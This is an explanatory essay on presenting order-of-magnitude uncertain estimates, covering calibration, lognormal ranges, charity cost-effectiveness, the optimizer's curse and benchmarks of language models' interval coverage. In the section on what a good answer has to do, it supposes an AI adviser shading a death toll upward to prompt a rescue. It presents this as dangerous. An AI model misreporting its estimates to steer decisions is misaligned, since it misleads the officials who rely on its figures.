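# How AI advisers should present highly uncertain numbers to decision-makers

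## What it means for an estimate to be uncertain by a factor of ten

People now ask AI systems for numbers that nobody knows precisely, such as how many people a disaster has killed, what it costs a charity to save a life, or how many cases a new disease will cause. Some of these numbers are uncertain by an order of magnitude, or a factor of ten, so the best available estimate could be ten times too high or too low. A human or AI adviser can still give a point estimate, which is a single best guess. It can also give a range and say how likely the range is to contain the true number. Officials, donors and doctors act on the answer, so its form matters as well as its accuracy.

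Take an official who, a few hours after an earthquake, asks an AI adviser how many people have died. Roads are blocked and most hospitals have not reported. The adviser answers with a 90% range of 300 to 30,000 deaths. A 90% range is a lower and an upper bound that the adviser expects to contain the truth nine times in ten, here with a 5% chance left over on each side. (An AI adviser's "belief" means only the probabilities that lie behind its answers. Nothing about inner experience follows.)

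### From the range to a set of probabilities

On an ordinary number line, 3,000 is much closer to the lower bound of 300 than to the upper bound of 30,000, but it is a factor of ten from each. A lognormal distribution suits this kind of belief. It is a skewed distribution in which the logarithm of the quantity follows a bell curve, and it arises naturally when several uncertain quantities are multiplied together, such as the number of people in the shaken area, the share of buildings that collapsed and the share of occupants who died. It also excludes negative death tolls, whereas an ordinary bell curve with the same two bounds would give them a probability of nearly 5%.

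The rest takes four steps.

1. *The median.* The natural logarithms of 300 and 30,000 are about 5.70 and 10.31. Halfway between them is 8.01, the logarithm of 3,000. So the median is 3,000: the adviser thinks the toll as likely to be above that as below. The square root of 300 × 30,000 gives the same number.
2. *The spread.* A bell curve keeps 90% of its probability within 1.645 standard deviations of its centre. The distance from the centre to either bound, on the log scale, is ln 10, or 2.303. The standard deviation of the logarithm is therefore 2.303 / 1.645, about 1.40.
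3. *The mean.* For a lognormal, the mean is the median times exp(σ²/2), where σ is the spread from step 2. That gives 3,000 × exp(0.98), about 8,000.
4. *The chance of passing a given toll.* A toll of 1,000 lies ln 3, or 1.10, below the centre, which is 0.78 standard deviations. The bell curve has about 78% of its probability above that point. A toll of 10,000 lies 1.20 above the centre, or 0.86 standard deviations, and about 20% of the probability lies beyond it.

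So an adviser with this one belief could correctly say "probably more than 1,000", "probably fewer than 10,000", "3,000, give or take a factor of ten" or "8,000 on average". Each statement could give a hurried reader a very different picture of the disaster.

A reader who wants one number from "300 to 30,000" may well take the midpoint, 15,150. This is a bad best guess because it is five times the median, and the adviser believes there is only a 12% chance that the toll is that high. The table compares it with the two defensible guesses. The last column gives the average distance, in deaths, between each guess and the true toll.

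| Single number | Value | Chance the true toll is higher | Average miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 3,000 | 50% | 6,700 |
| Mean | 8,000 | 24% | 8,200 |
| Midpoint of the range | 15,150 | 12% | 12,900 |

The median always gives the smallest average miss. But someone budgeting for many such disasters, at a fixed cost per death, would get the total right by planning on the mean of 8,000 deaths each time, and would fall far short by planning on the median of 3,000.

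The mean is also more fragile than the median, because two bounds don't determine the whole shape of a distribution. About 40% of the 8,000 comes from the 5% of cases in which more than 30,000 people died, and the range gives no detail about how likely different tolls above 30,000 are. Suppose that only 40,000 people were in the shaken area, so the toll can't be higher. Cutting the distribution off there lowers the mean from 8,000 to about 5,600, but the median only falls to about 2,800. When a quantity is this uncertain, the mean an adviser gives depends mostly on the adviser's opinion about the extreme cases.

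### Coverage, calibration and sharpness

Suppose the final count is 45,000. It falls outside the adviser's range, but this doesn't prove the range was bad, because the adviser gave a 5% chance to tolls above 30,000. We can tell whether the adviser's ranges are reliable only by checking them over many questions. Coverage is the share of questions on which the truth fell inside the stated range. Calibration is the match between stated confidence and how often the adviser is right, so a calibrated adviser's 90% ranges have 90% coverage. Single probabilities can be tested the same way. About one in five of the events to which the adviser gives a 20% chance should happen.

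People and language models are commonly overconfident, giving ranges that are too narrow for the accuracy of their estimates. In the earthquake example, if the evidence supports a range of 300 to 30,000 and the adviser narrows it to 1,500 to 6,000, the official gets a range that looks far more useful but has only about a 38% chance of containing the true number.

A useful range needs sharpness, meaning narrowness, as well as good coverage. An adviser could answer every question about deaths with "between zero and eight billion" and never be wrong. It could also answer every earthquake question with the range of tolls from past earthquakes of similar strength. Over many earthquakes, that range might have exactly the right coverage, but it would lack sharpness because it ignores the details of each earthquake, such as the hour it struck or how people in the area build their houses. Sharpness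 is useful only if coverage holds, so forecasters try to be as sharp as they can while staying calibrated.

This checking requires the adviser to state a level of confidence. Experts have long been reluctant to do so, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Communicating Uncertainty*. The intelligence analyst Sherman Kent complained about this reluctance among his colleagues, and climate scientists have resisted too, even after readers thought their vague forecasts expressed more confidence than they intended. An official who sees one earthquake in a career has too few cases to measure how often an adviser's ranges contain the true value, but the developer of an AI system that answers thousands of numerical questions can measure this if the system attaches a percentage to its ranges.

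### Chance, ignorance and weak evidence

The adviser's range could be wide for different reasons, which call for different responses. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2019) separates uncertainty due to chance (aleatory) from uncertainty due to lack of knowledge (epistemic). Next year's earthquake deaths are largely a matter of chance. The toll of an earthquake that struck this morning is mostly settled, but the official does not know it. Some chance remains, since rescuers may not reach people under the rubble in time. But most of the hundredfold spread comes from lack of knowledge, and a few hours of reports from the field could shrink it, so waiting has a value it would not have if the uncertainty were due only to chance.

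If someone has flipped a coin and covered it, the probability that it shows heads is ½, which expresses uncertainty about a fact. There is also a smaller uncertainty about the number ½ itself. A coin that starts heads up lands heads up about 51% of the time when flipped, and a US penny spun on its edge reportedly lands heads up only about 20% of the time. Finally, the whole model could be wrong, because a trickster may have supplied a coin with two heads.

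The most important distinction for advice is between what Van der Bles and colleagues call *direct* uncertainty, which is about the quantity itself, and *indirect* uncertainty, which is about the quality of the evidence behind the estimate. Advisers can express direct uncertainty as a range, while they usually express indirect uncertainty as a list of caveats or a grade for the evidence. Two advisers might both answer "300 to 30,000", one using a tested model of shaking, population and building strength, the other relying on a single unverified message. The official has reason to treat these answers differently, because the second adviser's range is likely to change a lot when better information arrives.

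A range meant to express an adviser's full belief should include doubts about the evidence, just as a 10% chance that the coin has two heads raises the probability of heads from 50% to 55%. Many published ranges leave such doubts out. A survey's 95% interval typically covers the chance variation in who is interviewed, but not the possibility that the sample was unrepresentative or the answers wrong, which van der Bles and colleagues note may be the larger problem. They cite two estimates of violent deaths in the Iraq war. One survey gave 601,027, with a 95% range of 426,369 to 793,663, and another gave 151,000, with a range of 104,000 to 223,000. The ranges do not overlap, so if both teams were counting the same deaths, at least one range excluded the true number. An AI adviser that presents such a range as its own 90% range adopts somebody else's assumptions without allowing for the chance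 that they are wrong.

If an adviser folds everything into one range, the official still can't tell whether a wide range comes from good data about something that varies a lot or from almost no data. It is better to widen the range for doubts about the evidence and also add a sentence describing the evidence. The range and the description need to stay distinct on the page. The International Agency for Research on Cancer puts processed meat and cigarettes in the same category, "carcinogenic to humans", because the evidence that each causes cancer is equally convincing. Van der Bles and colleagues report that this has often confused the public, since the category doesn't show how large each danger is.

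The quantity being estimated also needs a definition. "Deaths in the earthquake" may or may not include people still missing, people killed by a landslide an hour later, and people who die of their injuries the following week. When the possible answers span a factor of 100, the choice of definition usually accounts for only a small part of the spread, but it matters more as the range narrows.

### What a good answer has to do

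The adviser's answer has to match what the adviser believes, be clear to the official, and help the official make the decision. Meeting one of these requirements can make it harder to meet the others.

Van der Bles and colleagues rank nine ways of expressing direct uncertainty by how much detail they can carry. A complete probability distribution comes first, then a summary such as a 95% interval, then a bare range or a rounded figure. Next come predefined categories ("likely"), loose qualifying words, lists of possibilities and a general admission that one may be wrong. The last two are not mentioning uncertainty and denying that there is any. The adviser's 90% range ranks second. Without the "90%" it drops to third, and the official can no longer tell whether 30,000 is a plausible bad case or the worst imaginable. A complete distribution would represent the uncertainty most fully, but the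 90% range may serve a tired official better, because a curve on a logarithmic scale helps only readers who can interpret it.

An answer can also be faithful and clear but unhelpful. Suppose an official should call in foreign search teams only if there is a serious chance of more than 10,000 deaths. Few people could work out that chance in their heads from "between 300 and 30,000". "About a 20% chance of more than 10,000" gives it directly. However, the adviser's choice of threshold can affect the decision. Leading with "a 78% chance of more than 1,000" would report the same belief but might prompt a different response.

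Decision-makers sometimes don't need the full range of estimates. Van der Bles and colleagues quote Barack Obama's account of the meeting about whether Osama bin Laden was in a certain compound. Some officers put the chance at 30 or 40%, others at 80 or 90%, and Obama summed up by saying "this is basically 50–50". Leaving out the disagreement did no harm if the right decision was the same at 40% as at 80%, but otherwise the disagreement was the most useful information the officers had to offer.

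It is dangerous for an adviser to shade a number to produce the right action. An AI adviser might report "around 10,000 dead" because it reasons that a late rescue is worse than a wasted one. The search teams would set off, which may well be correct, but the press office, the hospitals and the finance ministry would also receive the figure and take it for a best guess. The British government's 2002 dossier on Iraqi weapons is a well-known example of uncertainty being removed on the way to a decision. As van der Bles and colleagues recount, a later official inquiry, the Butler Review, found no deliberate distortion, but it did find that warnings in the secret intelligence assessments were missing or not clear enough in the public document, which the government wanted for advocating its policy. An adviser does better to report its actual estimate and argue for the action separately, so that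 the official can distinguish the estimate from the caution.

### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published descriptions of how their models should handle uncertainty. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduced the current version of its Model Spec, the company's public account of intended model behavior, on 29 October 2026. Honesty and transparency is one of its five core values, and Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) says this includes being truthful about what the model is uncertain about. The February 2025 version had a rule headed "Express uncertainty", which *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists as a guideline, the weakest level of instruction. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), published in March, places truthfulness at a higher level, as a default that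 only an explicit instruction can override. An official who demands "just one number" has given an instruction about form, but the model still has to choose between 3,000 and 8,000 and decide whether to mention the range anyway.

Mowshowitz, in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, lists "calibrated" among the properties that make up honesty in the constitution Anthropic wrote for its model Claude. Read strictly, that is a standard one can test by counting how many of Claude's 90% ranges contain the true value. Anthropic warns in *Claude's Constitution* that Claude's behavior "might not always reflect the constitution's ideals". OpenAI, which has a comparable document, wrote in March that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", and listed calibrated expression of uncertainty among the behaviors that often need their own training techniques.

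## How such estimates are built, with cost-effectiveness as the example

Nobody can observe the cost of saving a life, so an adviser has to estimate it from quantities that are easier to measure. Fundraisers sometimes skip most of this calculation. The charity Nothing But Nets told donors that a $10 mosquito net can save a life, so that $100 would save ten. GiveWell (2017), an American organisation that researches charities and recommends where to donate, quotes this claim on its page about cost-effectiveness. The claim would be true only if every net saved someone who would otherwise have died. To estimate the cost of saving a life from the price of a net, an adviser also needs the chance that an unprotected child dies and the share of those deaths that nets prevent.

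Suppose a hypothetical charity protects children from a disease for $10 per child per year. Without protection, 1% of children die of the disease each year, and protection prevents 20% of those deaths. Spending $10,000 therefore protects 1,000 children for a year and prevents two of the ten deaths expected among them, so the cost per life saved is $5,000.

### How the errors combine

Suppose the adviser's 90% range for each of the three inputs is a factor of 3 either way, so the cost per child could be from $3.33 to $30. GiveWell's *Progress on Issues We Identified During Top Charities Red Teaming* (2025) gives a real example of a gap this size, in which two leading sources on maternal deaths in Nigeria differ by roughly a factor of 3.

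Multiplying the worst cases gives a range that is much too wide for a 90% range. Three factors of 3 make 27, so the range would run from $185 to $135,000. If the three errors are independent, the chance that all three inputs lie beyond their unfavourable bounds is 1 in 8,000. Usually one input is worse than expected while another is better, so the errors partly cancel.

On a logarithmic scale, multiplication becomes addition, and the variances of independent errors add up. If each of the three inputs has a lognormal distribution, its 90% range on this scale extends ln 3, or 1.10, either side of the centre. The combined range extends √3 × 1.10 = 1.90 either side. Since e^1.90 is about 6.7, the 90% range for the cost per life is a factor of 6.7 either way, or about $750 to $33,500. A fourth input with the same uncertainty would raise the factor only to 9.

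The most uncertain input accounts for most of the uncertainty in the final estimate. For example, one input uncertain by a factor of 10 and two uncertain by a factor of 2 combine to a factor of about 12, so an adviser with an hour to spare should spend it on the first input.

These figures assume that the errors are independent. But a badly run charity spends more per child and also prevents a smaller share of deaths, so both errors raise the cost per life. If every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.5 in this direction, the combined factor is about 15 and the range is $340 to $74,000. With perfect correlation, the factor is the full 27. Correlation can also narrow the range. Remote villages cost more to reach, but if children there are also more likely to die without help, the two partly offset each other.

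### Two averages from the same beliefs

If saving a life costs either $1,000 or $9,000, with equal probability, the average cost is $5,000. But a donor who gives $9,000 will save either nine lives or one, an average of five, or $1,800 per life. Both calculations are correct. They differ because the average of a set of reciprocals is not the reciprocal of the average.

The gap grows with the uncertainty. In the charity example, the standard deviation of the logarithm is 1.90 / 1.645, about 1.16. Averaging the cost per life gives $5,000 × exp(1.16²/2), about $9,800. Averaging the lives saved per dollar and then inverting gives $5,000 divided by the same factor, about $2,600. A donor with $1 million can therefore expect to save about 390 lives, but dividing the $1 million by the average cost per life gives only 102.

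Someone with a fixed budget needs the average number of lives saved per dollar, while an agency that has promised to save 100 lives, whatever the price, needs the average cost per life to plan its budget. An adviser that answers "about $5,000 on average" is giving the median and calling it an average. It has to say which figure it is reporting, because the two averages differ almost fourfold even when everyone agrees on the facts.

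GiveWell reports benefit per dollar as a multiple of the benefit from giving cash to poor households. Its *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models* (2023) gives a simplified example for mosquito nets in Uganda. Some of the inputs and the result are below.

| Quantity | Best guess | 25th percentile | 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per child under five reached | $22 | $18 | $30 |
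| Years of effective protection | 2.0 | 1.5 | 2.3 |
| Malaria death rate under age five | 0.6% | 0.3% | 0.9% |
| Reduction in malaria deaths | 51% | 45% | 58% |
| Benefit compared with cash | 18 times | 7 times | 27 times |

The last row is easy to misread because the 25th and 75th percentiles enclose only half of the probability. GiveWell therefore considers the true value as likely to lie outside "7 to 27 times" as inside it. If its beliefs are roughly lognormal, the 90% range would be about 3 to 70 times.

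### Why the best-looking option disappoints

Donors usually want to know which of many charities is best, but choosing the one with the highest estimate introduces another error. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that the chosen option tends to be worse than its estimate, even if every estimate is right on average. That option usually ranks first partly because it is good and partly because the error in its estimate favoured it.

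If three options are equally good and each estimate has an error with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate will be 0.85 too high on average. This overestimate is smaller when the options differ in true value, because the best option is then more likely to have the highest estimate. In a 2007 correction to their paper, Smith and Winkler put the average overestimate at 0.54 when the true values are one standard deviation apart and 0.21 when they are two apart. The original paper gave 0.22 and 0.05 because of a simulation error.

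The curse is severe when quantities are very uncertain. Suppose an AI adviser compares 30 charities that are in fact equally good, and each estimate is uncertain by a factor of 6.7, as above. The highest estimate typically lies about two standard deviations above the truth, which makes that charity look about ten times better than it is. Even if 90% of the 30 ranges contain the truth, the top-ranked charity's range does so only about 21% of the time. Mudd and colleagues (2025) describe the same problem in online experiments, where companies use one test both to choose a change and to measure its effect. The resulting estimates are too high, and the usual confidence intervals are no longer valid.

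Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior, meaning a distribution of what one would expect before seeing that estimate. Statisticians call the result shrinkage, because it pulls extreme estimates towards the typical value. If both distributions are bell curves, the adjusted estimate is

(m/s² + x/e²) / (1/s² + 1/e²)

where m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the prior, x is the new estimate and e is the standard deviation of its error. The noisier the estimate, the less weight it gets.

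For costs, the formula uses logarithms. Suppose charities of this kind typically need $20,000 to save a life, and 90% of them fall within a factor of 3 of that. A new calculation gives $5,000, with an error of up to a factor of 6.7. The calculation's variance is three times the prior's, so it gets a quarter of the weight, and the adjusted estimate is about $14,100, with a 90% range of $5,500 to $36,600. If the calculation had been accurate to within a factor of 3, both would have had equal weight and the adjusted estimate would have been $10,000.

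### Karnofsky's argument and the replies

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, argued for this kind of adjustment in *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011). He was criticizing donors who multiply rough guesses together and give to whatever scores highest. Such donors have no reason to prefer a solid estimate to a very rough one. Karnofsky compared a restaurant with three reviews averaging 5 stars to one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75. Most people would trust the second rating more. The website BeerAdvocate built the same judgment into a formula that treated each beer as if it had ten extra reviews at the site's average of 3.66. Under that formula, the first restaurant would score 3.97 and the second 4.70.

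Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, worked out the mathematics for the post. Suppose the prior has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and someone claims that an action is worth X, with an error whose standard deviation is also X. The adjusted value is X/(X² + 1). A claim of 10 is then worth about 0.1, and a claim of 1,000 about 0.001, so a bigger claim with a proportionally bigger error counts for less. Assuming a fixed 99.99% chance that the claim is worthless doesn't have this effect, because a big enough X will always outweigh the discount.

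But Karnofsky did not recommend putting numbers into the formula. He thought people can rarely state their prior for a charity's effectiveness well, and that a formula that leaves out most of what they know can be less accurate than an openly stated intuition.

The philosopher Toby Ord replied in the comments that Karnofsky was conflating two questions, whether to choose the option with the highest expected value and how to calculate that value. Ord accepted shrinkage as part of the correct calculation but disputed the use of a bell-curve prior for extravagant claims. The result that bigger claims count for less depends on that prior. Another commenter, Jonah S, pointed out that charities may differ by many orders of magnitude and that intuition is often insensitive to such differences, which is a reason to calculate.

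The choice of prior can matter more than the calculation. David Barry, also commenting on the post, started from a published estimate of $100 per life saved and assumed that the charity was better than 95% of its peers. The typical charity would then need about $4,500 to save a life if cost-effectiveness varied 10,000-fold across the middle 95% of charities, but only about $260 if it varied tenfold.

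*The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (Coverage Critic, 2019), by a former GiveWell analyst, takes the objection further. Shrinkage works well for an organisation with records of many past estimates and their measured outcomes, but most charitable programmes lack them. The analyst wrote that "a state of ignorance is not a probability distribution", and described wavering between probabilities of 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100 for a speculative technology before settling on 1 in 1,000. The essay recommends checking whether an option looks good under several models.

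I know of no formula that avoids this objection, but the objection doesn't justify using the unadjusted estimate. Leaving out the prior amounts to assuming that every cost is equally plausible beforehand, which nobody believes.

### A hundredfold error in a spreadsheet

In 2011 GiveWell investigated a figure from *Disease Control Priorities in Developing Countries*, a reference work from a joint project of the World Bank, the World Health Organization and others. The book's estimate of the cost of treating children for intestinal worms was $3.41 per disability-adjusted life-year, roughly a year of healthy life. That made deworming the second most cost-effective health programme in the book. GiveWell's *Errors in DCP2 cost-effectiveness estimate for deworming* describes months of correspondence with six scholars, who eventually supplied the spreadsheet behind the figure. The spreadsheet contained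 five errors, and correcting them raised the estimate to $326.43.

Nearly all of the calculated benefit came from curing one symptom, mental impairment caused by roundworm. Three of the errors inflated it:

- The spreadsheet counted every child at risk of the impairment as a child who had it, which overstated the number of cases 20-fold.
- It applied a figure for a million children to a group of about 209,000, which overstated the cases by another factor of 5.
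- It used a severity of 0.463, on a scale where blindness is 0.6 and death is 1. The published source had swapped two entries, and the correct severity was 0.024.

The other two errors concerned whipworm, and one of them made deworming look worse once the larger errors were corrected. A check against outside data exposed the problem, because the spreadsheet's inputs implied that Latin American children aged 5 to 14 lost about 11.2 million healthy years a year to roundworm, while the official figure was 31,000.

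Giving each input a range would not have revealed any of this. An analyst could have used those ranges in a Monte Carlo simulation, which shows how uncertainty about the inputs affects the answer by recalculating it thousands of times with values drawn at random from the ranges. But a simulation repeats any mistake in the model on every run, so the result would still have centred near $3.41. Even a factor of 6.7 either way gives only $0.51 to $23, which excludes both the corrected figure and GiveWell's own best estimate of $30 to $80.

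An adviser can allow for such mistakes only by judgment. Commenting on GiveWell's findings, Nick Beckstead gave a 10% chance that simple computational errors had thrown off another highly rated estimate in the book by a factor of 100, and a 30% chance that they had thrown it off by a factor of 10. If the adviser in the charity example allows a 10% chance that a mistake has made the cost look 100 times too low, the upper end of the 90% range rises from $33,500 to about $500,000.

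Will Crouch of Giving What We Can, a group that encourages charitable giving, warned that one unreliable source doesn't discredit cost-effectiveness estimates in general, and that people who search only for errors that make a programme look better than it is will find only those. The second warning applies to any adviser that checks surprising results more carefully than expected ones. Still, an estimate near the top of a long ranking deserves extra checking, because errors or chance can put an option there.

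### How GiveWell describes its own uncertainty

GiveWell tells donors that its figures, such as about $7,000 to avert a young child's death with malaria nets, are substantially uncertain and "should not be taken literally". In 2023 it said that it guards against the optimizer's curse mainly by adjusting the inputs to its estimates. For example, the main deworming trial found that treated children earned 10% more a year as adults, but GiveWell cuts this by 87%, to 1.3%, because nobody has replicated the result and it seems implausibly large. GiveWell says it can't tell whether the cut is too big or too small, since it never observes the true effect.

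Noah Haber, who shared first place in a contest for criticism of GiveWell, recommended ranking programmes by a pessimistic figure, such as the 20th percentile of a simulation's results. GiveWell answered that this would penalise uncertain programmes twice, once in the inputs and again in the result. Similarly, in the shrinkage example, if the $5,000 already reflects what the adviser knows about similar charities, moving it to $14,100 counts that knowledge twice.

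GiveWell also acknowledges that a simulation can't capture structural uncertainty, meaning doubt about whether the model includes the right things. Its deworming model was an example. Happier Lives Institute's *Deworming and decay* pointed out that GiveWell assumed 40 years of undiminished economic benefit, which conflicted with data from the main study it relied on. GiveWell's later review of its top charities found that it had also underestimated how many children would get nets without its campaigns. It raised its figure from 5–10% to about 25–30%, which lowered its estimate of nets' cost-effectiveness by 20–25% but didn't change any grants. Comparing several sources on disease burden, however, led GiveWell to make about $34 million in grants that it probably wouldn't have made otherwise, and to decline about $14 million that it probably would have.

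### When language models do the multiplication

An AI adviser can have every factor it needs for an estimate and still fail to combine them. Riccio, Maturo and Brezeanu (2026) tested this in *Energy estimates of open-weight large language models across stated food weights*, using a calculation with only two factors. The energy in a portion of food is its weight times its energy per gram, so four times the weight should give four times the energy. They asked seven models to estimate the energy in 168 foods, each at nine exact weights from a quarter of the usual portion to four times it.

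All seven models gave estimates that were too close to a typical portion. The study measured this with an elasticity, which is 1 if the estimate grows in proportion to the weight and lower if it grows more slowly. The elasticities ranged from 0.548 to 0.979. At an elasticity of 0.7, doubling the weight raises the estimate by only 62%. The four worst models overestimated small portions by 47% to 130% and underestimated large ones by 20% to 34%. They were within about 10% on average at the usual portion, so a test using only typical portions would have missed the problem.

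This resembles shrinkage, which makes sense when a measurement is noisy, but here it is a mistake because the weights were exact. The models also restated the weights correctly almost every time. When asked separately for the energy per 100 grams, the four models had median errors of only 11% to 21%. Their estimates therefore did not fully use information the models could supply.

Splitting the question into factors largely fixed this. Each model gave a figure for energy per 100 grams, and ordinary code multiplied it by the weight. For the four worst models, this cut the typical error at the extreme weights from a factor of 1.47–2.43 to 1.20–1.38. Asking the models to reason step by step also brought three of the four close to proportional scaling. Splitting still depends on accurate factors, and one model that already scaled well did slightly worse with it because its figures for energy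 per 100 grams were too low.

The study didn't include commercial hosted models, and working with known weights that span a 16-fold range is much easier than estimating an unknown death toll. But the result is a reason for developers to have an adviser state its factors and leave the arithmetic to code, which also lets a reader check each factor. The models' own probabilities gave little indication of the errors. The researchers extracted the probability each model assigned to every possible answer, and the middle 80% of that distribution contained the correct energy in only 4% to 67% of cases, depending on the model.

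## How often the truth falls inside the ranges AI models give

In the food experiment, researchers extracted probabilities from inside the models, but an official sees only the range that an adviser writes down. Since 2025, four teams have measured how often such ranges contain the true value. In all four tests, the ranges contained it less often than the models' stated confidence implied, by 11 percentage points in the best result and more than 80 in the worst.

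### Numbers from the news

Qin and Andriushchenko (2026) ran the largest of these tests, *QuantSightBench*. They generated 1,000 questions from news articles, with answers due between September 2025 and January 2026. One question was how far the world's silver supply would fall short of demand in 2025. Eleven models, all trained on data from before September 2025, answered the questions. In the main setting, each model could run unlimited searches of about 320,000 news articles from January to August 2025 before giving a median and a 90% range.

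No model's ranges contained the truth 90% of the time. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro came closest at 79.1%, followed by xAI's Grok 4 at 76.4% and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 at 75.3%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 reached 73.6%. GLM-4.7 (62.7%) and DeepSeek v3.2 (61.5%), whose weights anyone can download, came last. With 1,000 questions, chance can move each figure by about 2.5 points either way, which makes the order of the top three uncertain but is too little to explain why every model fell short of 90%.

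The models' ranges contained the truth less often as the true numbers grew. For answers between 1 and 10, most models' ranges contained the truth more than 80% of the time. For answers above 100,000, most did so less than 65% of the time, and several less than half the time. Part of this drop may come from grouping the questions by their true answers. A number that turns out to be very large is often one that forecasters underestimated, so even a calibrated adviser would miss more often in the top group. Grouping the questions by each model's own median would remove this effect. Still, the drop is a reason for caution when asking a model about deaths or disease cases, which can run to six figures.

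The models gave wider ranges, relative to the true number, when their estimates were further off. The width of the ranges therefore partly reflected how hard the questions were, but the models did not widen them enough.

### Scoring width and misses together

An adviser could reach almost exactly 90% coverage with useless ranges, by answering nine earthquake questions with "between 1 and 8 billion deaths" and the tenth with "exactly 7". Qin and Andriushchenko therefore also used the interval score, which Robert Winkler, co-author of the paper on the optimizer's curse, proposed in 1972. The score is a penalty, so lower is better. On a logarithmic scale, a 90% range from L to U with a true value of y scores

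ln(U/L) + 20 × ln(L/y) if y is below L, or + 20 × ln(y/U) if y is above U

The first term penalizes width, and the other terms penalize misses. The 20 is 2 divided by 0.10, the probability that the truth falls outside a 90% range. If an adviser raises its upper bound slightly, the width penalty always grows by that small amount, while the miss penalty shrinks by 20 times that amount whenever the truth lies above the bound. The two effects balance when the chance of such a miss is 1 in 20, which is where the upper bound of an honest 90% range belongs. This makes the interval score a proper scoring rule, under which a forecaster does best, on average, by reporting true beliefs.

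The table scores three ranges for the earthquake. The last column is the average score if the adviser's original belief was right.

| Range given | Score if 4,000 died | Score if 45,000 died | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 to 30,000 | 4.6 | 12.7 | 5.8 |
| 1,500 to 6,000 | 1.4 | 41.7 | 12.5 |
| 1 to 8 billion | 22.8 | 22.8 | 22.8 |

The narrow range wins if the toll is 4,000, but over many earthquakes it does about twice as badly as the honest range.

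GPT-5.4 averaged 7.32 on the news questions. If the paper uses natural logarithms, a calibrated adviser would get that score by giving ranges that extended by a factor of about 18 in either direction, which seems far too wide for most news stories. A few enormous misses may explain the score instead. A model that answers in millions when the question asks for single units is wrong by a factor of a million, which adds about 276 to its score for that question. One such mistake in every hundred questions would account for about 2.8 of the 7.32.

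Naming a confidence level in the prompt improved both coverage and score. When the prompt asked for a range without specifying 90%, coverage fell from 75.3% to 68.2% for GPT-5.4 and from 73.6% to 67.0% for Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-5.4's score also worsened, to 11.44. An official who asks for a range can get a better one by specifying the confidence level.

### Population statistics, powers of ten and supplied data

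Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, found much lower coverage on questions about populations. They drew 400 questions from a personality survey, an American health survey, international health statistics and job listings. One question was what percentage of Americans had smoked at least 100 cigarettes in their lives. They calculated the answers from the raw data and chose statistics not published in that form, so that models would have to estimate them. Eleven models gave a best guess and a 95% range: GPT-5.2, GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano and GPT-4.1; Claude Opus, Sonnet and Haiku 4.5; Gemini 3 Pro and Flash; and DeepSeek's reasoning and chat models.

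The models' 95% ranges contained the truth only 9% to 44% of the time, depending on the model and how much reasoning it did. The rate was 42.6% for Claude Opus 4.5, 20.0% for GPT-5.2 and 9.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5. The models' best guesses were often poor too. On the American health questions, their median answer was 18.0%, but the median true value was 40.3%.

Hobor and colleagues set nine of the models to low, medium or high reasoning effort where the model allowed it. Across these models, higher effort produced wider ranges but did not significantly improve coverage or accuracy. On the news questions, coverage rose from 65.4% at low effort to 72.6% at high effort for Claude Opus 4.5, but fell from 77.1% to 76.0% for GPT-5.1.

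An earlier study, *OPENESTIMATE* (Renda, Ross and colleagues, 2025), asked six models for complete probability distributions for 178 statistics on jobs, company finance and health, such as the average weight of American adults with diabetes. The models were GPT-4o, o3-mini and o4-mini from OpenAI, two sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1, and Qwen3-235B. For comparison, the researchers also estimated each statistic from just five cases, such as five patients, drawn at random from the data. The models' average errors were mostly no smaller than the errors of these five-case estimates. The best guess from o4-mini was more accurate than the five-case estimate on 74% of the health statistics, 51% of the finance statistics and 37% of the job statistics. It was more accurate than an estimate from 30 cases on only 38% of the health statistics and 9% of the job statistics.

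Unlike those two studies, *LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) used quantities that typically vary by powers of ten. Its benchmark, FermiEval, takes questions from a school science competition, such as how many pennies it would take to cover Pennsylvania, and records each answer as a power of ten. Models had to give both bounds as whole powers of ten. The main models were GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and a Grok model, all small and now old. The Grok model appears as Grok-3-mini in the paper's text and as Grok 4 Fast in its results. The models' 99% ranges contained the recorded answer about 65% of the time.

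Results for models released since mid-2026 are scarce. *CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and others as data analysts. For each task, the model gets an invented story and a table of data, and it can write and run code. Some tasks require it to estimate the size of a causal effect, such as how much irrigation increases soil erosion. Every model's 95% ranges contained the true effect less than 95% of the time. GPT-6 Astra had the best overall score on the main exam of 100 tasks, but its ranges contained the true effect only 46% of the time.

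| Test | What the models estimated | Stated level | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qin and Andriushchenko | Numbers in later news, with article search | 90% | 61.5% (DeepSeek v3.2) to 79.1% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| Hobor and colleagues | Population statistics, without search | 95% | 9% to 44% (eleven models) |
| Epstein and colleagues | Answers recorded as powers of ten | 99% | About 65% (average of small models) |
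| Leban and colleagues | Causal effects in supplied data | 95% | 46% (GPT-6 Astra) |

### Why the results differ so much

Differences between models explain only part of the spread. Claude Opus 4.5 took part in two of the tests. In one, its 90% ranges covered 65% to 73% of the news answers when it had background information but no search tool. In the other, its 95% ranges, which should have covered more, covered only 42.6% of the population statistics. Differences between the questions must account for much of that gap.

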